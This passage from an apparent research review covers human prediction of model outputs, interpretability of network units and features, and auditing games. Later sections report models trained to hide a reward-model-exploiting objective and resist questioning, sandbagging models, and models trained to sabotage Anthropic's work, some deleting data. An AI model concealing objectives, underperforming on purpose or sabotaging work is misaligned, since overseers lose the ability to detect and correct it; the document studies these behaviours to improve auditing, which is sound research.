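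*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested attribution maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier. Participants studied a classifier's answers alongside the maps, then predicted its answers to new pictures. The maps helped people recognise a biased classifier that relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. They did not clearly help in a test about why a classifier made mistakes on ordinary photographs. This makes sense if the classifier was relying on the right object, because a map shows where the decisive evidence is but not how the classifier used it.

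### Explanations that language models give of themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in words, and these explanations often imply something about other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such expectations come true. They had language models write related questions, asked people whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and then put the questions to the model. They used two measures:

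precision = expected answers that matched the model's ÷ questions with an expected answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions with an expected answer

Suppose an explanation implies answers to six of ten related questions, and the model gives five of those six answers. Precision is then 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, and the other four questions do not count. Generality is higher if the six questions are very different from one another. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between precision and generality.

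People judged the models' explanations of their yes-or-no answers to general-knowledge questions, with three people assigned to each related question. Precision ranged from 77% to 84%, depending on the model and on whether it explained before or after answering. On a second task, in which the model chose the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 replaced the human judges and precision was 85% to 93%. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

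Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with a correlation of about 0.01. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour any more predictable.

Chen and colleagues did not test how well people could predict the answers without explanations, so their figures cannot show what the explanations added. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* makes this comparison for GPT-4, using general-knowledge questions from the same collection. Its 28 participants predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, while their confidence rose much more. The difference is 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The paper's AI judges improved far more, but they first had to decide whether the model's answer could be inferred at all, so some of their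 gain may have come from attempting more questions.

The largest test used only AI predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared predictions with and without explanations for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained why. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient from the same dataset. Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models. Because a predictor that starts at 90% has less room to improve than one that starts at 60%, Mayne and colleagues also calculated the share of the possible improvement:

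normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 80% is 10 points out of a possible 30, or a normalised gain of 33%. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11 to 37%.

| Study | Who predicted | What explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, general knowledge | people | not measured |
| Chen and colleagues, choice of reply | GPT-4 | not measured |
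| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | 28 people | 2 points |
| The same paper | weaker AI judge | about 31 points |
| The same paper | stronger AI judge | about 15 points |
| Mayne and colleagues | five AI models | 4 to 11 points |

The good evidence that these explanations help comes from tests with AI predictors. The test with people was small and used an old model, and nobody has shown that people would benefit as much from them as the AI predictors did in Mayne and colleagues' experiment.

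Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five AI predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, a car could either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Does a correct prediction show that someone knows the cause?

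The main objection to all these tests is that people can predict an output without knowing what produces it. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study could simulate a network by filling in a worksheet, without knowing which inputs mattered. Many got the right answer this way but did little better than chance when one input changed.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first one's reasoning, yet its explanations produced about nine-tenths of the original gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another capable model would also have given for that answer. They attribute the remaining tenth to models' knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage from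 self-knowledge.

The usual reply is that a correct prediction is better evidence that someone knows what causes the model's decisions if the tester chooses the questions well. Suppose a loan model decides by postcode alone, but an auditor thinks it decides by income. Richer applicants mostly live in the favoured postcodes, so both explanations give the same prediction for 90 of 100 ordinary applicants. The auditor therefore scores 90% with the wrong explanation. If the tester uses only the other ten applicants, such as rich people in unfavoured postcodes, the auditor scores zero.

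This narrows the gap between predicting and explaining, but only for rival explanations that the tester has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues have a practical way to find such explanations. The wrong options in their test are edits that an AI investigator thought promising enough to try but that made little difference. A predictor cannot dismiss these as obviously irrelevant, as it could random edits.

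Good test cases can also be unrealistic. Mayne and colleagues took their cases from real records because invented changes can produce patients who make no medical sense. But causes that usually occur together are hard to separate using real records. For example, there may be very few rich applicants in unfavoured postcodes. Hase and Bansal accepted some odd sentences, including one about a film "vibrant with devoid events", because a model will produce an output for any input. Testers who want to separate linked causes may also have to accept some strange cases.

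The choice of questions also changes the scores. In the experiment with 28 people, participants without explanations predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the new question changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the tester reports how the questions were made.

Longer outputs make it harder to decide what counts as a correct prediction, since nobody can guess a whole summary word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as correct if the output is among those the reader expected. The paper also requires the explanation to narrow the reader's expectations, because a reader who expects almost any output will nearly always be right.

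Karvonen and colleagues limit their claims to what drives a model's behaviour, because even perfect predictions of how changes to the input affect its answers would not settle how it works internally. They also point out that anyone who can run the model does not need to predict its answer. They use prediction as practice for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but did not mention it.

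The harder form of counterfactual test, in which people look for a change that alters the output, comes closer to measuring whether they know the cause. Hase and Bansal asked for predictions instead because they are easier to collect in large numbers. But someone guessing at random would get about half of yes-or-no predictions right, and would choose the right fact to change only one time in eight if there were eight facts and only one mattered.

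## Can people tell what a single part of a network responds to?

Anyone who explains a mechanism inside a network has to know what its parts respond to. To test whether people can tell what one part responds to, researchers show them examples that strongly activate it and ask them to recognise another, or to spot one that doesn't belong. People can do this reliably only if they can see something the examples have in common.

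### Spotting the word that does not belong

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised a test of this kind for topic models, statistical programs that find recurring themes in large collections of documents. A topic is a list of words with probabilities, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. Researchers don't specify the topics in advance, so they have no list of correct topics to compare the model's topics with.

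Chang and colleagues therefore took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. Most people can find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the five topic words have no visible connection, people have to guess and are right about one time in six.

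Eight people judged each set of words. In one topic from *New York Times* articles, the model had grouped "taxis" with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican". Seven of the eight chose "taxis" as the intruder and missed the real one. A wrong answer counts against the topic rather than the person.

Researchers usually judged topic models by how well they predicted the words in documents they had not seen. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, and the kind that generally predicted best did worst in the tests with people. Across all the models, those that predicted better tended to get lower human scores. This may be because the best predictor learns topics that are related to one another, so its intruders could have come from a similar topic and been harder to spot. The test is still in use. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*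 (2026) applies a five-word version, with some obvious intruders to check that people are paying attention.

### Choosing between two images

Researchers can run many photographs through an image network and rank them by how strongly they excite a given unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, built a two-choice task from such rankings. In its standard form, participants see nine reference images that strongly excite the unit and nine from the opposite end of the ranking. They then choose which of two new photographs excites the unit more. Their choices are scored against the unit's measured activity, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

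Borowski and colleagues wanted to know whether synthetic reference images help people tell what a unit responds to. A program makes each image by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the unit's activity. These images are appealing because they should contain only what activates the unit, whereas a photograph of a bird leaves unclear whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or the sky behind.

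Ordinary photographs helped people more than synthetic images did. The ten participants in the first experiment answered correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and they gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about image networks did no better than lay people. These scores are close to a best case, because Borowski and colleagues chose test photographs from the two extremes of the ranking.

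### Nine networks compared

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the two-choice task to find out whether larger and more accurate networks have units that are easier to understand. They selected nine networks that differed in several ways:

| What differed | Networks compared |
|---|---|
| Size, from 6.8 to 89 million learned values | GoogLeNet up to ConvNeXt-B |
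| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B (a transformer for images) |
| Training data, about 1 million or 400 million images | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each with a "CLIP" version trained on more data |
| Training to resist deliberately misleading images | ResNet-50 and a "robust" version |

Zimmermann and colleagues collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 online participants on 767 randomly selected units. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and larger datasets did not raise the score, and ConvNeXt and ViT scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but was unrelated to how well people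 did with photographs. Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did for every network they were tested on.

The study was planned to detect differences of 10 percentage points, the size the researchers considered important in practice, so it could have missed smaller differences between architectures. Units within the same network varied considerably, so an average of 80% includes some units that people understood well and others that they barely understood.

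Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units this way would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. This is one reason researchers are interested in automated scores that imitate people's judgements.

### Success by elimination

People can sometimes choose correctly in the two-choice task without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weak reference images all show corn and one of the test photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly exciting reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Guessing would give a score of 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32.

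In the original experiment, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves gains of 23 and about 26 points, which reverses the order. But the normalised gains, which allow for the different baselines, are almost identical:

ResNet-50: (83 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 57.5%

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) ÷ (100 − 53.6) = 56.9%

The safest conclusion is that the task cannot be used to rank these two networks. It also overestimates how well people can tell what a single part of a network responds to, by an amount that depends on the network.

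Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the two-choice task with tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. Participants saw images that activated a feature, with the relevant areas marked, and either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described it in words. The researchers scored clicks on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They tested features from six image transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

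An ordinary ViT-B, trained on labelled images, had a click score of 86. Four newer general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80, and people's descriptions of their features also fitted the images less well. All five models are about the same size and have nearly the same architecture, so the differences probably come from their training. Features that responded to a small area of the image were generally easier to understand than those that responded to much of it. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score.

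### Images that excite a unit less strongly

In Zimmermann and colleagues' main experiment, the strongly exciting images for each unit all came from its top 200, out of more than a million. The 80% score therefore reflects what people know about only a tiny fraction of the images the unit might respond to.

For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the team repeated the test with photographs that activated the unit less strongly. The reference images still came from the very top of the ranking, but the test images came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activity. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Units that people had understood well in the easy version were not necessarily understood better than others in the harder ones.

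Even the 99th percentile is a high level of activity, since only one image in a hundred excites the unit more, but in a collection of a million that is still 10,000 images. Suppose a unit's top 200 images all show dogs' faces, but the next several thousand include teddy bears and fur coats. Someone who calls the unit a dog-face detector will pass the easy test and fail the harder one. The evidence would support the claim that dogs' faces excite the unit most, but not that the unit detects dogs' faces. The difference matters because the unit passes its activity on to the rest of the network for every image, including those that excite it moderately.

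The harder test might be unfair if units behaved differently at their highest activity than below it. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activity and found only a smooth decline. This makes a sudden change in behaviour less likely, though several overlapping patterns could produce the same curve. Images that excite a unit moderately may also contain only a faint or partial version of the pattern it responds to, in which case some people who understood the unit would still have chosen wrongly.

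Written descriptions have the same weakness. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid online workers to judge whether the described concept was present in a range of inputs, for 100 units in each of two models. Descriptions based only on the inputs that activated a unit most strongly tended to be too specific and did not cover weaker activity. The best method was the only one designed to explain the unit's whole range of activity.

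### Features of language models

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test to features from sparse autoencoders. The reader sees five short passages. Four contain highlighted words that activate the feature. The fifth, the intruder, does not activate it and has random words highlighted. Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

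On 56 features from SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. If we allow for lucky guesses, they knew the answer about 56% of the time. The same correction lowers a score of 80% on the two-choice image task to 60%, so the gap between the two results shrinks from 15 points to about 4.

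Paulo and Belrose also divided each feature's activity into ten levels and took all four activating passages from the same level. Accuracy averaged 78% at the highest levels and was lower at the others. This is an easier test of weak activity than Zimmermann and colleagues' because the reader can learn from weak examples instead of applying an idea formed from strong ones. In another version, all five passages activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. A language model found a very weakly activating passage among four very strongly activating ones 51% of the time, which suggests that many features respond to visibly different things at different strengths.

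The main limitation is that Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves, and they know what such features tend to look like. Other human tests of language-model features are similarly small. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a description of a feature and chose which of two similar texts would activate it. With the best descriptions, they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50, or 87%. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators each make 450 predictions about 30 features, mainly to check whether an AI judge agreed with them.

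When people do badly on a test that uses descriptions, it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the feature is confusing or the description is poor. Paulo and Belrose wanted to avoid this problem. However, someone who can spot an intruder may be unable to say what the other passages share, and an auditor eventually has to put an explanation into words.

### Whether units are the right parts

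If a network spreads a concept across many units, each unit may look confusing even though the concept is simple. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 481 people on two image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. The researchers selected 80 units from each network and, for each unit, found a pattern of activity across its layer that was common in the images that activated the unit most. Participants did the two-choice task with either the units or the patterns. To make elimination harder, the researchers tried to match what the weak and strong reference images showed.

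| Correct answers | Single units | Patterns across units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood the patterns better than the units in both networks, and the patterns influenced the networks' outputs at least as much. There was no clear difference between the two networks when people judged units, but when they judged patterns, they understood ResNet-50's better. Zimmermann and colleagues found that nine networks were about equally interpretable, but they measured this on units, so it might not hold for features.

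Researchers still disagree about whether features are generally easier to understand than units. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call the evidence inconclusive because features from sparse autoencoders did better in some studies but were fragile or unstable in others. In their own experiments on image models, standard measures of these features' interpretability did not correlate with one another.

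### What a part responds to and what it causes

A person may know exactly what excites a part of a network without knowing how that part affects the output. Suppose that a unit responds to wheels. It might make "car" more likely, make "boat" less likely, or have little effect. The same photographs would excite the unit in each case, so even a perfect score on the two-choice task would not show which was true. Paulo and Belrose likewise point out that tests in which people or models predict a feature's activity from a description are entirely correlational and may miss the feature's effects on the output.

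To test whether people understand those effects, researchers have to change the part's activity and see whether people can recognise or predict what happens. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) includes a small test of this kind. Three graduate students read descriptions of 100 features from two language models. For each feature, they chose which of three sets of text matched the description. Only one set came from amplifying that feature while the model was writing. The paper used their choices to check whether an AI judge could do the same task.

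## How long do skilled auditors take to find why a model misbehaves?

The tests described so far give people a specific question, such as what excites a unit or how a model will answer. An auditor of a misbehaving model has to search more widely, because the cause could lie in the prompt, the training data or any part of the network. Researchers study this search with *auditing games*, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team, which isn't told what the behaviour is, tries to find and explain it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a game with four teams that produced one of the few detailed records of how long people worked. Three teams succeeded, and the fastest needed an hour and a half.

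### The idea of an auditing game

In *Automating Auditing*, Hubinger (2021) proposed such games for language models. The proposal built on an exercise at OpenAI in which one researcher modified an image network and another had to use interpretability tools to work out what had changed, without looking at the network's mistakes. For instance, the modified network might label any picture of a dog with a cat as a rifle.

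Hubinger's version has three players. A judge specifies how a language model should behave, an attacker modifies a model so that it breaks the specification, and an auditor describes what is wrong with the modified model. The auditor can inspect the model's internals and run it on new inputs, but can't see the training data or the original model. The judge, who knows exactly what the attacker did, scores the description. For example, if the attacker trained the model on media from one side of politics, an auditor who reports only that the model talks about politics too much gets a medium-low score for finding part of the modification.

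The judge can also give a high score to an answer that differs from the attacker's intention. In another of Hubinger's examples, the attacker tries to remove all mention of transformer language models from the training data but leaves in some text about BERT, a well-known transformer. The auditor reports that the model knows about BERT but doesn't know what a transformer is. This answer matches what the model actually learned, so the judge accepts it.

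Hubinger argued that free exploration shows how well researchers can understand some things about a model, whereas a game tests whether they can find a problem that someone has tried to hide. But large language models have many flaws that nobody planted, so an auditor might report one of these and miss the planted one. Anthropic's game avoided much of this difficulty by eventually showing the teams one planted behaviour and asking them to find its cause.

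### How Anthropic planted the objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the company prepared the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second AI model that scores the chat model's answers by imitating human judgements. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chat model can learn to exploit them. Anthropic invented 52 such errors, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

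The training had three parts:

1. The model learned from AI-written documents that reward models really have these 52 biases.
2. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and left out the other five.
3. Alongside this, Anthropic trained it never to admit why it behaved this way. Without this part, the model readily said that it wanted a high score.

The trained model also exploited the five biases that Anthropic had held out. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would have been unlikely to show the other five. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the claim that reward models rate them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. This objective was the root cause in the answer key.

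### What the teams had to submit

The people who trained the model did not tell the auditing teams how they had done it. After the teams had investigated freely, Anthropic gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other bad behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models. According to the full paper by Marks and colleagues, a team also had to list more than 90% of the biases, or at least 47 of the 52.

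Asking for a list makes it harder to pass with a superficial explanation. An auditor who thinks the model just favours chocolate has no reason to expect it to urge people to vote as well. However, the invented documents described all the biases, so a team that found the documents could copy the list from them or prompt the model to list all the reward-model biases it could. A complete list therefore shows that the team found the right documents, but not that it checked each behaviour in the model.

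The paper reports both serial hours, the time during which at least one person was working, and researcher-hours, the total working time of everyone on the team.

| Team | What it could use | Serial hours | Researcher-hours | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | yes |
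| 3 | Weights, training data | 6 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | Neither weights nor training data | 14 or more | 70 or more | no |

Each team's time was measured until it discovered that the model knew about the reward-model biases. Anthropic regards this as the key breakthrough, but the team still had to compile the list and write its explanation, so the times are shorter than the full audits. They also exclude the work of training the sparse autoencoders. Team 4 never made the discovery, so its figures are only minimums, and any average has to account for that.

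### Why the times don't rank the tools

Teams 1 and 2 had the same access, yet team 2 used about twenty times as many researcher-hours. Team 3 had no sparse autoencoders and still finished sooner than team 2. Because teams with the same tools differed this much, one team per condition is too few to show how much time a tool saves. Team 1 also became a separate team only after the game had begun, so Anthropic had not set up all four teams in advance for a fair comparison.

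Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, because there were few teams and because real training data may not contain a small set of documents that fully explains what is wrong with the model. Karvonen and colleagues raise a similar concern about auditing games in general, saying it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help as much with natural ones.

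Anthropic calls access to the training data crucial. All three successful teams found the documents about reward-model biases, while team 4, which failed, had no data to search. But team 4 also lacked the weights, so its failure could have come from either restriction or both. No team was in the situation Hubinger proposed, with the weights but not the data, so we can't tell from the game whether skilled people could have found the objective by studying the model alone.

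### Sparse autoencoders and ordinary search

The teams tried several ways to find the model's objective. They chatted with the model and listed its odd habits. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it rated its sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. They also wrote the start of its answer as a private note about what to avoid mentioning. The model sometimes continued the note with a reminder not to mention reward models.

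The researcher on team 1 used a sparse autoencoder. They gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One responded to text about reward-model biases, and the passages that activated it most strongly came from the invented documents.

Team 1 could have made its discovery without a sparse autoencoder, so its 90 minutes are not evidence that the tool saves time. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and Anthropic later noticed that a search engine might connect them without the model. It tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and the same sentence found the important documents just as well. This is a simpler explanation than the initial one, which was that the researcher had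 extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

Anthropic also describes a case where the two methods give different results. Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model included chocolate in an omelette recipe. A semantic search with the recipe as the query finds only other recipes. The sparse autoencoder features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model biases, and by switching these on and off, Anthropic could show that they help cause the model to include chocolate. This is a better argument for sparse autoencoders, because the auditor can start from the behaviour and find a cause they had no reason to search for.

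However, Anthropic had trained the autoencoder on the audited model's own activity and data, including the invented documents, an advantage that auditors might not usually have. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, tried a general-purpose autoencoder. They planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model from Meta, and published the modified model so that others could practise on it. One feature was active both on the invented documents and when the model exploited a variety of biases, such as adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote.

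In the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to text about machine learning. An auditor might have seen that the feature linked the odd behaviours without realising what it meant. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a game with human teams, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have led auditors to the objective.

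The replicated model also reveals less under questioning than Anthropic's original. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude write conversations designed to get the model to reveal its objective, then trained the model to resist them. After this training, it almost never revealed the objective, even when the questioner already knew it. Indirect methods also failed, both having the model write the user's side of a conversation and having it continue a third-person description of an assistant. On the original model, these had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively. A team that depended on questioning would probably take longer with the replication, but no published work on it has measured this.

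### Reading the steps behind a single answer

Auditors sometimes want to know how a model produced one answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with *attribution graphs*, which show the features that contributed to an output and how they affected one another. They first trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs that had 30 million features. For each prompt, a program traced the connections between active features and removed those that mattered little. A person then worked out what the remaining features meant and grouped the ones with similar roles.

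For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation on the real model. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

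A trained reader can reportedly often spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking the explanation can take more time. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) gives a similar figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person.

These times apply when the method works, which Lindsey and colleagues estimate is about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If an unsuccessful graph took as long to read as a successful one, the average cost of an explanation would be

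1 to 2 hours per graph ÷ 0.25 = 4 to 8 hours per explanation

The true figure could be lower, since readers may give up early on some graphs, or higher, because the calculation leaves out the follow-up experiments.

The estimates are less reliable than the times from the auditing game. Lindsey and colleagues did not time a group of readers, and they judged for themselves whether a graph had given them satisfying insight. They had also built the tool, so they already knew its interface, which they say takes some time to learn. The tasks differ too. A graph explains one output on one prompt, while Anthropic's teams had to find the common cause of 52 behaviours. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious has only modest evidence that a model is safe.

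They also applied the method to the model from Anthropic's auditing game, this time already knowing the objective. One feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested. When they removed the dialogue format, the same messages activated it only once in 100 cases. This suggests that training had tied the biases to the model's role as an assistant, whatever the conversation was about.

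Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the features related to the biases. One of the five held-out biases was a supposed preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. Suppression lowered the probability that the model would begin such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another case, the model had answered a question about law schools and was about to change the subject. Suppression reduced the share of responses that went on to mention the emergency number from 42% to 6%, and the share that mentioned voting from 56% to 0%. These results support the answer key because they show that the model's knowledge of the biases helped cause the behaviours.

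The model's habit of suggesting chocolate in recipes had a less clear-cut cause. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly, and features that respond to recipes in general contributed more. Training had apparently given the model both a direct habit of suggesting chocolate and a general objective of scoring well with reward models. Both causes mattered, because suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who said the model had simply learned to put chocolate in recipes would have failed Anthropic's test, although that explanation is partly right for this behaviour.

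### Recognising planted triggers from a tool's output

Anthropic's teams could choose their own experiments. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested people on a much narrower skill, recognising the cause of a planted error from pictures produced by an interpretability tool. They planted 12 triggers in ResNet-50, each of which made the network give a particular wrong label.

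Four triggers were small patches pasted into a picture, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Another four changed the style of the whole picture, for example by making it look like jellybeans. The last four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork, which could make the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on at least 82% of test images, but the natural objects worked on only 31 to 43%.

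Nine tools then generated or selected images that should push the network towards each wrong label. If a tool worked well, its images for "cicada" would look like forks. Casper and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For every trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

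No single tool let people identify the triggers more than half the time. After allowing for lucky guesses, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% of participants knew the answer.

People who saw the output of every tool did best, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the tools helped people recognise the styles reliably. Images made to activate individual units inside the network were less useful than images made to activate the output for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues think this is partly because recognising a trigger usually involves several units.

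The study did not report how long people took. Participants did only the last part of an audit, because the researchers had already set the tools to investigate a particular wrong label. Their low scores don't show that skilled auditors would fail, since an auditor could guess from the pictures that a fork was the trigger and test the guess by pasting a fork into new photographs. But choosing from eight options was easier than naming the trigger unaided. Casper and colleagues also point out that planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects, so real errors may be harder to find.

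### Audits with a fixed time limit

Another way to measure effort is to set a time limit and see what auditors achieve within it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this with a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The auditors had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing worse than they could. Two were sandbagging and the other three were harmless.

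A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours for the first phase and classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the same models to see whether the models' performance improved. They ended with two correct classifications, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

More time would probably have helped. The auditors had not trained one of the harmless models at all, and they had not trained the second sandbagging model on the task where it was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that training the models in these ways would have corrected both mistakes. But some harmless models also improved with training, so this method would still have produced false alarms.

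The 240 person-hours in this game far exceed the 31 researcher-hours used by the slowest successful team in Anthropic's, but the games' difficulty is hard to compare because the planting teams had different aims. Taylor and colleagues allowed theirs to add strange but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, specifically to mislead the auditors. Their auditors also had to clear the harmless models, whereas Anthropic's teams had a single model and knew something was wrong with it.

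A more recent game had a very different outcome. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic. An AI agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and summaries. One researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs and classified all five correctly.

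The agent's overall report had identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts usually mentioned the sabotage by the other two, but the agent left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. One expert therefore needed two hours after a machine had done most of the searching.

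The sabotaging models were also easy to recognise once the researcher found the right transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to evade an audit, and some deleted data or wrote in their reasoning that they intended to sabotage Anthropic. The researcher only had to classify the models, and finding what in their training caused the sabotage could have taken much longer.

A short audit can miss most of the evidence when it is less obvious. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people had 90 minutes to examine records of research projects, rather than models. They fully identified the method of sabotage in only 17% of cases.

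How much auditors know at the start probably also matters. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes games in which auditors compare two similar models and try to tell which one has learned a hidden harmful behaviour. With language models, effective methods needed some hint about the kind of input that would reveal the behaviour. Anthropic's teams eventually received a much larger hint, an example of the behaviour they had to explain. The time auditors take in a game is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what they had been told when they started.

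## How should time and effort be measured?

In Anthropic's auditing game, three teams found the model's objective and a fourth worked for at least 14 hours without finding it. Any summary of how long such an audit takes has to include the fourth team. One way to include it is to report F(t), the probability that an auditor has given a correct account by time t. If F(2) is 30% and F(10) is 70%, with t in hours, then 30% of auditors succeed within two hours and 70% within ten hours. F(t) may level off below 100%, because some auditors might never succeed.

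The average time among successful auditors is easier to calculate but can be very misleading. If 10% of auditors succeed with tool A, taking an hour on average, and 90% succeed with tool B, taking three hours on average, A looks three times as fast even though 90% of its users failed. A good tool can also raise the average by turning failures on hard cases into slow successes.

### Including the audits that failed

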